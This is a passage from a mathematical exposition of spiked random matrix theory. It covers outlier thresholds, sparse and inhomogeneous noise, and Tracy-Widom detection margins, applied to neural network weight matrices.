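$$(\alpha - 1)\, m\sigma^2 > \sigma^2\sqrt{nm}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \alpha > 1 + \sqrt{n/m}.$$

This is the same factor as before. The excess squared norm gives the right answer for both kinds of row, so it is safer to use than the length of the change.

Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, proved this without assuming normal noise. They studied samples of many variables, a few of which have an unusual variance. Each variable is a row of the matrix and each sample is a column. They require independent, identically distributed noise with a finite fourth moment, a weaker condition than the finite moments of every order in Ding's theorem for fixed spikes. With σ = 1 and c = n/m, an unusual variance α produces an outlier eigenvalue of $WW^\top/m$ if α > 1 + √c, and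 the outlier converges to

$$\alpha + \frac{c\,\alpha}{\alpha - 1}.$$

Multiplying by m and setting R = αm turns this into the formula for z² above. The theorem also covers c greater than 1, so transposing the matrix gives the column factor, 1 + √(m/n).

Baik and Silverstein illustrated the limits with single simulated matrices. In a 1,000 by 2,000 example, the unusual variances included 3 and 4, above the threshold of 1.71, and the predicted outliers were 3.75 and 4.667. A matrix with normal entries gave 3.784 and 4.591, and one with ±1 entries gave 3.757 and 4.666. With 2,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the predictions were 6 and 6.667. The normal matrix gave 5.852 and 6.401, and the ±1 matrix gave 6.011 and 6.725. For outliers above the bulk, the largest error in any example was about 5 per cent, in a matrix of only 100 by 200.

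When n is smaller than m, a quiet row produces a singular value below the lower end of the bulk if its variance is below 1 − √c. A row of zeros makes one singular value exactly zero. In the running example the critical variance is 0.39, and a row with one fifth of the normal variance gives a singular value near 34σ, while the bulk starts at 41σ. Quiet rows could therefore explain the singular values that Staats and colleagues found below the bulk in some trained matrices, although other departures from independent noise could also produce them. Quiet columns do not produce singular values below the bulk in a matrix with more columns than rows.

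If one row and one column are both noisier than the rest, each must be noisy enough on its own to produce an outlier singular value. *Spiked separable covariance matrices and principal components* (2019) treats matrices with unusual variances in both rows and columns and finds that each outlier comes from one or the other. *Local Law and Outlier Eigenvalues of Spiked Separable Covariance Matrices* (2026) gives an explicit condition for each case. One compares an unusual row variance with a critical value for rows, and the other does the same for columns. Both critical values depend only on the matrix without the unusual rows and columns.

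### Rows that are long by chance

In dense normal noise, an unaltered row does not come near the threshold by chance. The longest of 4,096 rows has a squared length only about 5 per cent above average, and it would need to be 61 per cent above to reach the threshold. Sparse matrices are different, because when each row has few non-zero entries, one row can easily have twice as many as its neighbours.

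Tikhomirov and Youssef (2019), in *Outliers in spectrum of sparse Wigner matrices*, worked out exactly when such rows produce outliers. Their matrix is symmetric, n by n. Each entry on or above the diagonal is non-zero with probability p, independently of the others, and the non-zero values are bounded random numbers with mean zero and variance one. The average squared length of a row is therefore np. Let R be the largest squared row length. They proved that, if np grows without limit, the ratio of the largest absolute eigenvalue to

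$$\rho = \theta + \frac{np}{\theta}, \qquad \theta = \sqrt{\max(R - np,\; np)},$$

converges to one. When R is below 2np, the maximum is np and ρ equals 2√(np), the edge of the bulk. When R stays above 2np by a fixed proportion, there are outliers.

The factor of 2 agrees with 1 + √(n/m) for a square matrix. The location also agrees, because ρ simplifies to R/√(R − np) above the threshold, and the formula for z² gives the same expression when n = m and σ² = p.

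Alt, Ducatez and Knowles (2019), in *Extremal eigenvalues of critical Erdős-Rényi graphs*, obtained the same transition independently, and their approach shows where the 2 comes from. They treat the matrix as a graph, with a vertex for each row and an edge for each non-zero entry. Near a vertex with unusually many neighbours, a sparse random graph looks almost like a tree. Let the root of the tree have D children and every other vertex d children, and look for an eigenvector that takes the value $x^k$ at every vertex k steps from the root. If every edge has weight one, the eigenvalue equations are

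$$\lambda = D x \quad \text{at the root}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{x} + d x \quad \text{everywhere else}.$$

Equating the two gives x² = 1/(D − d) and λ = D/√(D − d), which is ρ with R = D and np = d. This is an eigenvector only if its squared length is finite. Level k of the tree has $D d^{k-1}$ vertices, each contributing $x^{2k}$, so the sum converges only if dx² < 1, which means D > 2d. The root then holds a share ½(1 − d/(D − d)) of the squared length, which falls to zero as D approaches 2d. Biroli and colleagues found the same expression for the share at each of the two positions of a single large entry.

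Alt and colleagues prove a sharper correspondence for random graphs. With high probability, every vertex whose degree (its number of neighbours) is clearly above 2d gives exactly one outlier above the bulk and one below it, and the only other outlier is the trivial top eigenvalue. For sparse matrices with random weights, the squared row length replaces the degree.

In an Erdős-Rényi graph, each pair of n vertices is joined independently with probability p. Tikhomirov and Youssef show that its non-trivial outliers appear when np falls below

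$$\frac{\log n}{\log(4/e)} \approx 2.59 \log n.$$

The constant sets the average degree at which some vertex is likely to reach twice that average. The degree of a vertex is nearly a Poisson variable with mean np, and the probability that it reaches 2np is roughly exp(−np(2 log 2 − 1)), where 2 log 2 − 1 = log(4/e). Among n vertices, at least one is likely to reach 2np when this probability is about 1/n. For 4,096 vertices the formula gives an average degree of 21.5. The correction to this limit is large at such sizes, and the more accurate expression for the largest degree in the paper by Alt and colleagues gives about 15.

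### How far the comparison with spikes goes

Tikhomirov and Youssef point out that their formula looks just like the spike formula. To explain why, they reduce the longest row and its mirror-image column to ordinary length and move the remainder into a separate matrix. This matrix has two non-zero eigenvalues, ±√(R − np), and treating it as a spike added to well-behaved noise reproduces their theorem exactly. They stress that this argument is not rigorous. The split is only approximate, and the row was chosen for its length, so the spike and the noise are not independent. Their proof instead counts closed paths in the graph. Diaconu (2022), in *Finite Rank Perturbations of Heavy-Tailed Wigner Matrices*, also describes the connection as a heuristic.

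A rectangular version would be more useful for weight matrices, and the tree calculation extends to it easily. If rows and columns alternate along the tree, with averages of mp non-zero entries per row and np per column, a row with D non-zero entries has a finite eigenvector when D − mp exceeds p√(nm). This is the excess-squared-norm rule with σ² = p, though the derivation is again only heuristic.

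*Extreme singular values of inhomogeneous sparse random rectangular matrices* (Dumitriu and Zhu, 2022) covers part of this case. It studies random graphs between two sets of vertices, where edge probabilities can vary from pair to pair. If the average degrees on each side are nearly equal and grow faster than log n, the largest singular value of the centred matrix converges to the Marchenko-Pastur edge, so chance produces no outliers. When the degrees are of order log n or smaller, the paper gives an upper bound of the right order of magnitude, but the constant is unspecified, so the bound does not locate a threshold in the row length. The exact factors 1.61 and 2.64 therefore rest on the theorems for fixed spikes and inflated variances. For rows that are long by chance, the proofs by Tikhomirov and Youssef and by Alt and colleagues cover symmetric matrices.

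### Two rows, and then a block

Changes in several rows can combine. Suppose vectors of equal length ℓ, with cosine κ ≥ 0 between them, are added to rows 1 and 2. The combined change has rank at most two, with singular values ℓ√(1 + κ) and ℓ√(1 − κ). If the vectors are identical, these are ℓ√2 and zero, so each row needs only half the usual excess in squared length. If the vectors are perpendicular, both singular values equal ℓ, so each row needs the same excess as it would alone.

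When a change has several non-zero singular values, Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi show that each must pass the threshold by itself to produce an outlier. The first outlier therefore depends on the largest singular value of the change, which lies between the length of its longest row and the square root of the sum of all its squared entries. A single row with enough excess will produce an outlier, but an outlier can also appear without such a row. For example, raising every entry of a 10 by 10 block by 10σ gives θ = 100σ, well above the threshold, even though each of the ten rows has an excess of only 1,000σ², about a seventh of what a row would need alone.

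The block's changes combine into one large singular value because its rows are all identical. Flipping the signs of whole rows and columns leaves that value unchanged, since the pattern is still a product $uv^\top$. If the sign of every entry is chosen at random, the block instead behaves like a small noise matrix. By the Bai-Yin theorem, which Dumitriu and Zhu extend to sparse matrices, the largest singular value of a p by q matrix of random signs is close to √p + √q when both dimensions are large, compared with √(pq) when all the signs are equal. For a 10 by 10 block, these formulas give 6.3 and 10. The random-sign formula is slightly too high at this size, where a typical value is about 5.6.

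If no two changed entries share a row or a column, the singular values of the change are the absolute sizes of the individual changes, so each one has to exceed 82σ on its own. The following table compares these patterns for 100 entries, each changed by d, in the 4,096 by 11,008 matrix.

| Position of the 100 entries | Largest singular value of the change | Smallest d for an outlier | Result for d = 10σ |
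|---|---|---|---|
| One row or one column, any signs | 10d | 8.2σ | Outlier at 172σ |
| 10 by 10 block, equal signs | 10d | 8.2σ | Outlier at 172σ |
| 10 by 10 block, random signs | about 5.6d | about 15σ | None |
| Scattered, no shared row or column | d | 82σ | None |

For k entries in general, the largest singular value is d√k in the first two cases. For a square block with random signs it is about 2dk^{1/4}, so quadrupling the number of entries lowers the required change by a factor of only √2. For scattered entries it stays at d. All four patterns have the same sum of squares, 10,000σ² at d = 10σ, so the total amount of change in a matrix says little about whether an outlier will appear. (If the 100 positions are chosen at random, about one pair will happen to share a row. That pair has a singular value of d√2, still far too small at d = 10σ.)

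The last row of the table needs some caution because the theorem keeps the number of spikes fixed while the matrix grows. Many scattered changes act as additional noise and move the bulk. One hundred entries at 82σ raise the average variance by 1.5 per cent, and 2,500 entries at 80σ would raise it by 35 per cent. At that point, comparing entries with a threshold calculated from the original σ no longer makes sense.

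Blocks also show that structured noise can have outliers even when all its rows have the same length. *On spectral outliers of inhomogeneous symmetric random matrices* (Altschuler, Oliveira Santos and colleagues, 2024) gives an example built from a graph of separate cliques, which are groups of vertices all joined to one another, with a random sign on every edge. If each vertex has d neighbours, every row of the matrix has squared length d, yet there are outliers as long as d grows no faster than log n. When d is much smaller than √(log n), they appear because there are so many cliques that at least one will have only positive signs. That clique is an equal-sign block with eigenvalue d, far outside the bulk, which ends at 2√d.

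Denser graphs produce no outliers when the random weights have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. Altschuler and colleagues prove this for any graph once d grows faster than log n. More generally, their theorem covers symmetric matrices whose entries may have different variances, as long as the variances in each row sum to one. These matrices have no outliers if the largest standard deviation of any entry, multiplied by √(log n), tends to zero.

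## When some rows and columns are noisier than others

If some rows and columns are noisier than others, the same change can produce an outlier in one position and not in another. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a change to a single entry must exceed 64σ to produce an outlier if its row and column have ordinary noise, and 128σ if the rest of its row and column has no noise.

### Local resolvent terms

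In the determinant condition for a single entry, $G_{ii}$ and $H_{jj}$ belong to the changed row and column. With unequal variances, each row and each column has its own value of these terms. Writing $r_i = zG_{ii}$ and $c_j = zH_{jj}$, the condition for an outlier at z is

$$\theta^2\, r_i\, c_j = 1.$$

A spike with many non-zero coordinates depends on weighted averages of these terms instead:

$$\theta^2 \Big(\sum_k u_k^2\, r_k\Big)\Big(\sum_l v_l^2\, c_l\Big) = 1.$$

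If all coordinates of u and v have the same size, these are plain averages over the whole matrix. The threshold for a delocalized spike therefore depends on those averages, while the threshold for a single entry depends on that entry's row and column.

The variance profile determines all of the terms. Let $\sigma_{kl}^2$ be the noise variance in row k and column l. The earlier argument about long rows of independent numbers still works, except that each squared noise entry now averages to its own variance. This gives

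$$r_k = \frac{1}{z - \sum_l \sigma_{kl}^2\, c_l}, \qquad c_l = \frac{1}{z - \sum_k \sigma_{kl}^2\, r_k}.$$

There are n + m equations, one for each row and column. Bigot and Male (2020), in *Freeness over the diagonal and outliers detection in deformed random matrices*, solve them by iteration. They insert a guess on the right-hand side, compute new values on the left, and repeat until the values stop changing. The noise in the rest of the changed entry's row and column matters, but the variance of the entry itself has almost no effect because it is only one term among thousands.

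Beyond the bulk edge, $r_i$ and $c_j$ both fall as $z$ increases. The threshold is therefore $1/\sqrt{r_i c_j}$, with both evaluated at the edge.

### Silent rows and columns

If a square matrix has equal noise everywhere except in row i or column j, the edge stays at 2σ√n, because one unusual row among thousands does not move the bulk. At that edge, the term for an ordinary row or column is 1/(σ√n). For a row without noise, the sum is zero, so $r_i = 1/z = 1/(2\sigma\sqrt{n})$, half the ordinary value. Halving one of the two terms raises the threshold by a factor of √2, and halving both doubles it.

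| Position of the changed entry, n = m = 4,096 | Threshold | Singular value from a change of 100σ (edge at 128σ) |
|---|---|---|
| Row with 1.5 times the usual noise variance, ordinary column | 45σ | 147σ |
| Ordinary row and column | 64σ | 141σ |
| Silent row or silent column, the other ordinary | 91σ | 130σ |
| Silent row and silent column | 128σ | 100σ, inside the bulk |

When the row and column both have no noise, the changed entry is the only non-zero number in either, so θ is itself a singular value of W. Noise does not increase this singular value, so it stands out only if θ itself is larger than the bulk edge.

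A noisier row has the opposite effect and lowers the threshold. If row i has ρ times the usual noise variance and column j has κ times the usual variance, the equations give

$$\theta^2 > \sigma^2 n\,(2-\rho)(2-\kappa).$$

With an ordinary column (κ = 1), the condition is that the row's total expected squared length, θ² + ρσ²n, must exceed 2σ²n, the same rule as for a long row. At ρ = 2 the threshold for θ reaches zero because the row is about to produce an outlier without any change.

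For a rectangular matrix, the corresponding condition is

$$\theta^2 > \sigma^2\left(\sqrt{n} + (1-\rho)\sqrt{m}\right)\left(\sqrt{m} + (1-\kappa)\sqrt{n}\right),$$

as long as both factors are positive. In the 4,096 by 11,008 matrix, the ordinary threshold of 82σ becomes 104σ in a silent column, 133σ in a silent row and 169σ if both are silent. A super weight in a quiet column must therefore be larger than the equal-variance formula suggests.

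### When only the totals matter

The location of the change again doesn't matter if all the rows have the same total noise variance, even if the individual entries share it very unevenly. Geng, Liu and Zou (2024), in *Outliers for deformed inhomogeneous random matrices*, proved this for symmetric matrices and changes confined to a few coordinates. If each row's variances add up to nσ², the threshold is σ√n and the outlier lies at θ + σ²n/θ, as for equal variances. The theorem requires noise that is symmetric about zero, with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. It also limits how much of the noise any single entry can hold, and this is the same limit that Altschuler and colleagues needed to rule out outliers in pure noise. The result extends to nonsymmetric square matrices if every row and every column has the same total variance.

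Their theorem covers band matrices, in which all the noise lies near the diagonal. A changed entry far from the band has no noise, but it has the same threshold as an entry inside the band because its row and column each have the usual total noise.

The random scatter of the outlier does depend on position. For normal noise, Geng and colleagues found that the size of the scatter is proportional to the largest standard deviation of any entry. Part of the scatter comes from the noise at the changed entry, and another part depends on the probabilities of a random walk between the changed positions, with steps that follow the variance profile. A band matrix and a matrix with equal variances can therefore have the same average outlier location but different scatter around it.

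Bigot and Male derived the same threshold from their equations for square matrices with equal row and column totals. They tested the predicted outlier location in 400 by 400 matrices with K permutation patterns of noise, so each row had about K noisy entries. For a spike of size 40σ spread over the whole matrix, the predicted location was 50σ. The outlier was clearly visible near 50σ once K reached 4, although the theory assumes much denser noise.

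### Simulations with unequal totals

In another experiment, Bigot and Male divided a 360 by 400 matrix into four blocks. The variance in the upper-right (90 by 300) and lower-left (270 by 100) blocks was 200 times that in the other two. They compared a spike spread evenly over the whole matrix with a change to the single entry in the upper-left corner.

Spread-out spikes between 5.6σ and 20σ produced a separate singular value at about 4σ to 10σ, even though the equal-variance threshold would be 19.5σ, taking σ² as the average variance. This singular value appeared in a gap between two bands of noise singular values. The gap exists because the strong noise in the lower 270 rows is confined to 100 columns, so it can fill at most 100 of the 270 directions available to those rows, and the other directions contain only faint noise.

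Bigot and Male found no outlier for single-entry changes of the same sizes. The corner entry lies in a low-noise block, but its row contains 300 noisy entries and its column contains 270. The row and column each have about twice the average noise variance. A spread-out spike reaches the faint directions in the lower rows, but the corner entry does not. Larger spikes of both kinds produced an outlier, but at different locations.

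This example also shows that uneven noise can make a spike easier to detect. *BBP transition and the leading eigenvector of the spiked Wigner model* (2026) reports a related effect in symmetric matrices. For a spike with equal coordinates, the critical strength does not change monotonically with the parameters of the variance profile, and more variation in the noise can lower it.

The equations for $r_k$ and $c_l$ assume that W contains only noise and the spike under study. If W also contains another fixed matrix Y, such as the rest of a network's learned structure, Y links rows to columns and the resolvent is no longer close to diagonal. One could still locate outliers using only the diagonal entries, calculated with Y included. Bigot and Male compared this approximation with one that also keeps the off-diagonal entries that Y creates.

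Their test used the same block-shaped noise and took Y from a random matrix with entries half as large as the average noise. They replaced its three largest singular components with spikes of 80σ, 60σ and 40σ in the same directions. All three spikes produced outliers. The diagonal approximation gave the wrong locations for them, while the full formula matched the simulation. The same happened in a 340 by 510 example modelled on a noisy image, where each entry's variance equalled its mean. For a trained matrix with many learned directions, solving for $r_i$ and $c_j$ alone may therefore give a wrong location even if the variance profile is correct.

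The proofs cover less than the simulations do. Bigot and Male prove explicit error bounds for complex normal noise with any variance profile, but only for complex z far enough from the real line. In the 360 by 400 block example, the required distance is about 8.5σ, nearly a fifth of the way to the top of the noise spectrum. Their calculations on the real line are therefore only numerical evidence for the method. Bigot and Male also cite stronger bounds by Erdős and collaborators that apply outside the bulk and cover noise that is not normal. Geng and colleagues cite independent work by Bandeira, Cipolloni, Schröder and van Handel on symmetric matrices with unequal row totals.

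### Bulk edges of other shapes

Uneven noise can also change how the singular values thin out near the bulk edge. Suppose their density near the edge b is proportional to $(b-s)^p$. For a random, delocalized spike, Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi give conditions on p that separate three cases:

| Exponent p | Spectral threshold | Overlap just above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or negative (above −1) | None: a spike of any size produces an outlier | Not applicable |
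| Above 0, up to 1 | Positive | Grows from zero |
| Above 1 | Positive | Jumps to a positive value |

The Marchenko-Pastur law has p = ½. The boundary is at p = 1 because a jump requires the averaged resolvent to have a finite slope at the edge. Singular values at a distance x below the edge contribute to that slope in proportion to $x^{p-2}$, whose integral near x = 0 is finite only if p exceeds 1.

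*Discontinuous BBP transitions* shows how unequal column variances can produce such an edge. Let column j have variance $f_j\sigma^2$, where $f_j$ varies between 0 and $f_{\max}$ with a density proportional to $(f_{\max}-f)^{a-1}$. The bulk edge then has exponent p = a − 1, and the overlap jumps, if a exceeds 2 and

$$\frac{n}{m} > \frac{2}{(a-1)(a-2)}.$$

If n/m is below this value, the edge has the usual square-root shape. (The paper adds its spike to the covariance matrix, but the theorem of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi gives the same distinction for a spike added to W.)

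When a = 5, the 4,096 by 11,008 matrix satisfies the condition because its n/m of 0.372 is above the critical value of one sixth. The noisiest columns then have up to six times the average variance, σ². The edge rises from 169σ to 203σ, and the threshold for a delocalized spike rises from 82σ to 140σ. At the threshold, the left overlap jumps from zero to about 0.41 and the right overlap to about 0.31.

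For a change to one entry, the equations simplify to

$$\theta^2 > \sigma^2 n\,(f_{\max} - f_j).$$

The changed column must become longer than the noisiest column that the distribution allows. This requires an addition of 157σ in a column with no noise, 143σ in a column of average variance and 111σ in a column with three times the average variance. The required addition approaches zero in the noisiest columns. The noise singular values nearest the edge come from these columns, so even a small addition to one of them can produce the largest singular value.

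An outlier also moves away from this kind of edge faster. At a jump, its distance from the bulk grows in proportion to the excess above the threshold, rather than with the square of the excess as at a square-root edge. In the example with uneven columns, raising θ 10σ above the threshold moves the outlier by about 3.6σ.

In a finite matrix of this type, a spike can become visible well below the limiting threshold. Few columns have variances near the maximum of 6 times the average, so the noisiest of 11,008 would typically have about 5.1 times the average. This puts the largest noise singular value near 197σ instead of 203σ and lowers the spike size needed for a visible outlier by roughly 15σ. *Discontinuous BBP transitions* predicts that, with the limiting edge held fixed, the range of spike sizes that can be visible below the limiting threshold narrows only as $N^{-1/a}$ for matrices of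 size N. Its simulations, averaged over 10,000 samples with a = 3, agree with the prediction. Individual samples differ widely because the result depends on the few noisiest columns.

The paper also gets a jump without unequal column noise, by adding a diagonal matrix to symmetric normal noise. The diagonal entries lie between 0 and $h_{\max}$, and their density falls off near the maximum in the same way. The overlap jumps if a exceeds 2 and σ√N is at most $\sqrt{(a-2)/a}$ times $h_{\max}$. For a = 3, σ√N must be at most 0.58 times $h_{\max}$.

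The simplest jump in the overlaps occurs when the changed entry's row and column have no noise. The entry then produces a singular value equal to θ, however small θ is, and its singular vectors each have a single non-zero coordinate. In the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this singular value lies among the noise singular values until θ reaches 128σ. It then becomes the largest, and both overlaps for the top singular vectors jump from zero to one, even though the bulk has an ordinary square-root edge. *Eigenvalue Crossings and Discontinuous BBP Transitions in Spiked Euclidean Random Matrices* (2026) describes the same kind of crossing in matrices built from clouds of random points. In its example, the spike's direction is already the second principal component below the threshold, and it becomes the first when its eigenvalue exceeds the largest noise eigenvalue.

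## How far above the threshold a real matrix needs to be

The threshold σ(nm)^{1/4} is exact only in the limit of infinitely large matrices. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of normal noise it equals 64σ, but a single changed entry needs to reach about 73σ before it reliably shows up in the largest singular value. The extra 14 per cent is needed because the largest singular value of pure noise varies from draw to draw, and because an outlier just above the threshold is so close to the bulk edge that its own random variation can hide it.

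### The largest singular value of pure noise

Johnstone (2001), in *On the distribution of the largest eigenvalue in principal components analysis*, worked out how the largest singular value $s_1$ of a normal noise matrix varies. For m at least as large as n, his result is

$$s_1^2 \approx \sigma^2(\mu + \tau t), \qquad \mu = \left(\sqrt{m-1} + \sqrt{n}\right)^2, \qquad \tau = \left(\sqrt{m-1} + \sqrt{n}\right)\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{m-1}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)^{1/3}.$$

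Here t is a random number whose distribution, the Tracy-Widom law, is the same for every large matrix. It has mean −1.21 and standard deviation 1.27. It exceeds 0.45 with probability 10 per cent, 0.98 with probability 5 per cent and 2.02 with probability 1 per cent.

Taking the square root shows that raising t by one moves $s_1$ by

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\right)^{1/3},$$

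which is a convenient unit for distances near the edge. In the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this Tracy-Widom unit is 0.157σ. The largest noise singular value therefore averages 127.8σ, slightly below the edge at 128σ, with a standard deviation of 0.2σ. In the 4,096 by 11,008 matrix the unit is 0.147σ.

The unit shrinks as the matrix grows, in proportion to $n^{-1/6}$ for a fixed shape. Johnstone's argument for this exponent starts from the density of singular values, which falls to zero like the square root of the distance to the edge. The number of singular values within a relative distance $x$ of the edge is therefore proportional to $nx^{3/2}$, which is about one when $x$ is of order $n^{-2/3}$. The edge itself grows like $\sqrt{n}$, so the unit is of order $\sqrt{n} \cdot n^{-2/3} = n^{-1/6}$.

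The Tracy-Widom approximation is good even for small matrices. In 10,000 simulated 10 by 10 matrices, Johnstone found 95.4 per cent of the largest values below the theoretical 95 per cent point. For 100 by 100 matrices, the share was 95.0 per cent. *Accuracy of the Tracy-Widom limits for the extreme eigenvalues* (Ma, 2012) improved the constants by subtracting ½ from both dimensions instead of 1 from the longer one, so that the error shrinks like $n^{-2/3}$ rather than $n^{-1/3}$. In 40,000 simulated 400 by 100 matrices, 50.2 per cent of the largest values fell below the theoretical median with the new constants and 51.6 per cent with the old. Ma's proof excludes square matrices, but the simulations show the same accuracy for them. *On the largest eigenvalue of Wishart matrices with identity covariance* (El Karoui, 2008) showed that Johnstone's constants also work when one dimension grows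 much faster than the other.

### An outlier leaves the edge slowly

Let the spike be 1 + δ times the threshold. The location formula then gives

$$z^2 - s_+^2 = \sigma^2\sqrt{nm}\left(1 + \delta - \frac{1}{1+\delta}\right)^2 \approx 4\delta^2\sigma^2\sqrt{nm}.$$

The distance from the edge depends on the square of δ, so a small excess over the threshold produces a very small movement. For a square matrix the distance is exactly

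$$z - s_+ = \sigma\sqrt{n}\,\frac{\delta^2}{1+\delta}.$$

With n = 4,096 and δ = 0.1, it equals 0.58σ, which is 0.45 per cent of the edge, or 3.7 Tracy-Widom units. A spike 5 per cent above the threshold puts the outlier only one unit above the edge, while a spike 20 per cent above the threshold puts it 13.5 units above.

The critical window is the range of spike sizes around the threshold in which the spike moves the largest singular value by no more than the natural variation of the edge. Setting √n δ² equal to $n^{-1/6}$ gives a relative excess δ of order $n^{-1/3}$. By Ding's theorem, the largest singular value follows the location formula once δ exceeds $n^{-1/3}$ by a factor of $n^{\varepsilon}$, for any fixed ε > 0. For smaller spikes, it stays within roughly a Tracy-Widom unit of the edge. At n = 4,096, $n^{-1/3}$ is 1/16, or about 6 per cent, and halving the window would take eight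 times as many rows and columns.

The overlaps also differ from their limits inside the window. At the threshold the limiting overlap is zero, but Ding's bound allows the overlap in a finite matrix to be of order $n^{-1/3}$, compared with $1/n$ well below the threshold. The top singular vector may therefore point noticeably towards the changed row.

### A margin for a stated false-alarm rate

A practical test compares the largest singular value with a cutoff that pure noise rarely exceeds. For a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the cutoff is at t = 2.02, which is 128.31σ in the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. A spike 7 per cent above the threshold produces an outlier whose expected value is at this cutoff. Because outliers scatter around their expected value, the test detects such a spike only about half the time.

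Just above the threshold, the standard deviation of the outlier is about σ√(2δ) in normal noise. For a spike 10 per cent above the threshold (δ = 0.1), it is 0.42σ, twice that of the largest singular value of pure noise. Such a spike therefore passes the test about three times in four. For a spike to pass 95 per cent of the time, the outlier's expected value must be 1.645 standard deviations above the cutoff, which requires a spike 14 per cent above the threshold.

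| Matrix | Tracy-Widom unit | Distance from edge to 1% cutoff | Margin for 50% detection | Margin for 95% detection | Spike size at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 by 100 | 0.29σ | 0.53σ | 26% | 52% | 15σ |
| 1,000 by 3,072 | 0.18σ | 0.36σ | 10% | 19% | 50σ |
| 4,096 by 4,096 | 0.16σ | 0.31σ | 7% | 14% | 73σ |
| 4,096 by 11,008 | 0.15σ | 0.29σ | 6% | 12% | 92σ |
| 8,192 by 28,672 | 0.13σ | 0.26σ | 5% | 9% | 135σ |

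For large matrices, a good approximation to the 95 per cent margin is

$$\delta \approx 1.4\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\right)^{2/3}.$$

These margins rely on the outlier's scatter being normally distributed, which is only roughly true so close to the threshold. The error is probably a percentage point or two for the larger matrices, and the 100 by 100 figures are less reliable.

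Testing a whole network requires a stricter cutoff, because a 1 per cent false-alarm rate gives about two false alarms in 200 matrices of pure noise. The upper tail of the Tracy-Widom law falls quickly, roughly as $\exp(-\tfrac{2}{3}t^{3/2})$ times a factor that makes it smaller still. At t = 4 the false-alarm rate is about one in 4,000. In the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, using this cutoff raises the margin for 95 per cent detection only from 14 to 16 per cent.

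Errors in the noise scale σ matter more. A Tracy-Widom unit is 0.12 per cent of the edge in this matrix, so underestimating σ by 0.25 per cent lowers the cutoff by two units and raises the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to between 15 and 20 per cent. With 17 million independent entries, the sampling error in σ is only about 0.02 per cent. But in a trained matrix, learned directions that account for 1 per cent of the total variance would raise the standard deviation by 0.5 per cent and the calculated edge by 0.64σ, which could hide a spike that the table counts as detectable.

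The same cutoff works for a matrix that already has outliers. If W is noise plus r spikes, its (r + 1)th largest singular value cannot exceed the largest singular value of the noise alone. Johnstone proves a similar result for samples in which r directions have unusual variances, and applies it to 162 recordings of a speech sound, each described by 256 numbers. Three eigenvalues clearly stood apart from the rest. The fourth was 3,447, while the 99 per cent point for pure noise was 1,768, and the excess continued down to the twelfth. Johnstone interprets this as a real departure from equal variances. A significant result therefore rules out the noise model but does not show that a few isolated spikes are the cause.

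### The noise already at the changed entry

When a spike sits on one entry, the scatter of its outlier depends on the distribution of the noise. Capitaine and colleagues proved this for a change θ to one diagonal entry of a symmetric N by N matrix. In the units of W, for θ above the threshold and large N, the difference between the largest eigenvalue and its expected location is distributed as

$$\lambda_1 - \left(\theta + \frac{\sigma^2 N}{\theta}\right) \approx \left(1 - \frac{\sigma^2 N}{\theta^2}\right)(X_{ii} + g),$$

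where $X_{ii}$ is the noise at the changed position and g is an independent normal variable with mean zero and variance

$$\frac{(m_4 - 3\sigma^4)N}{\theta^2} + \frac{2\sigma^4 N}{\theta^2 - \sigma^2 N}.$$

Here $m_4$ is the average fourth power of an off-diagonal noise entry. In the real symmetric model, diagonal noise entries are √2 times as large as the others. The distribution of such a sum, called a convolution, is not normal if the noise is not normal, however large the matrix.

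The reason is visible in row i of the eigenvector equation. Let x be the rest of that row, and let $\hat{G}$ be the resolvent of the matrix without row and column i. Eliminating the other coordinates leaves

$$\lambda_1 = \theta + X_{ii} + x\,\hat{G}(\lambda_1)\,x^\top.$$

The change and the noise appear only as the sum θ + $X_{ii}$. The last term combines thousands of small contributions, so its fluctuations are normally distributed. It also depends on $\lambda_1$, and solving for $\lambda_1$ gives the factor 1 − σ²N/θ², which is the slope of the location formula.

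The same elimination works for an entry of a rectangular matrix. Let x be the rest of row i, y the rest of column j, and $\hat{X}$ the noise with both removed, with resolvents $\hat{G}$ and $\hat{H}$. The outlier z then satisfies

$$\left(z - z\,x\hat{H}x^\top\right)\left(z - z\,y^\top\hat{G}y\right) = \left(\theta + X_{ij} + x\hat{H}\hat{X}^\top y\right)^2.$$

Again θ and the noise at that position enter only through their sum. For normal noise, adding up the variances of the random terms gives

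$$\text{Var}(z) = \sigma^2\,\frac{(\theta^4 - \sigma^4 nm)\left(\theta^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2(n+m)\right)}{\theta^2(\theta^2 + \sigma^2 n)(\theta^2 + \sigma^2 m)},$$

or σ²(1 − σ²n/θ²) for a square matrix. The margins in the table use this formula.

An extreme example is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in which every noise entry is +σ or −σ with equal probability. Adding 128σ to one entry makes it either 127σ or 129σ. The expected outlier is at 160σ, but the actual ones cluster around 159.25σ and 160.75σ, with a scatter of only about 0.2σ within each cluster. (The theorem of Capitaine and colleagues does not formally cover two-valued noise. They point out, however, that their argument about fluctuations does not use the assumption that excludes it.)

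The noise at the changed position matters less closer to the threshold, because the slope approaches zero. In a square matrix with normal noise, this noise accounts for 75 per cent of the outlier's variance at twice the threshold and 17 per cent at 1.1 times the threshold. The margins in the table should therefore change little if the noise is not normal, as long as its tails are light enough that the Tracy-Widom law still holds at the edge.

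If we define θ as the observed weight of a trained network, noise included, the non-normal term disappears. In a square matrix, with θ at twice the threshold, this definition also halves the standard deviation of the outlier, from 0.87σ to 0.43σ.

### Spread-out spikes and outlier rows

For a general spike, $u^\top X v$, the noise in the direction of the spike, replaces the single entry. For the uniform spike, which adds θ/N to every entry, this noise is the sum of all the noise entries divided by N, which is nearly normal by the central limit theorem. Capitaine and colleagues prove that the outlier's fluctuations are normal for this spike, with a variance that depends on the noise only through σ. If the spike were spread evenly over the matrix, the distribution of the same outlier at 160σ would be a single bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.87σ, even with two-valued noise.

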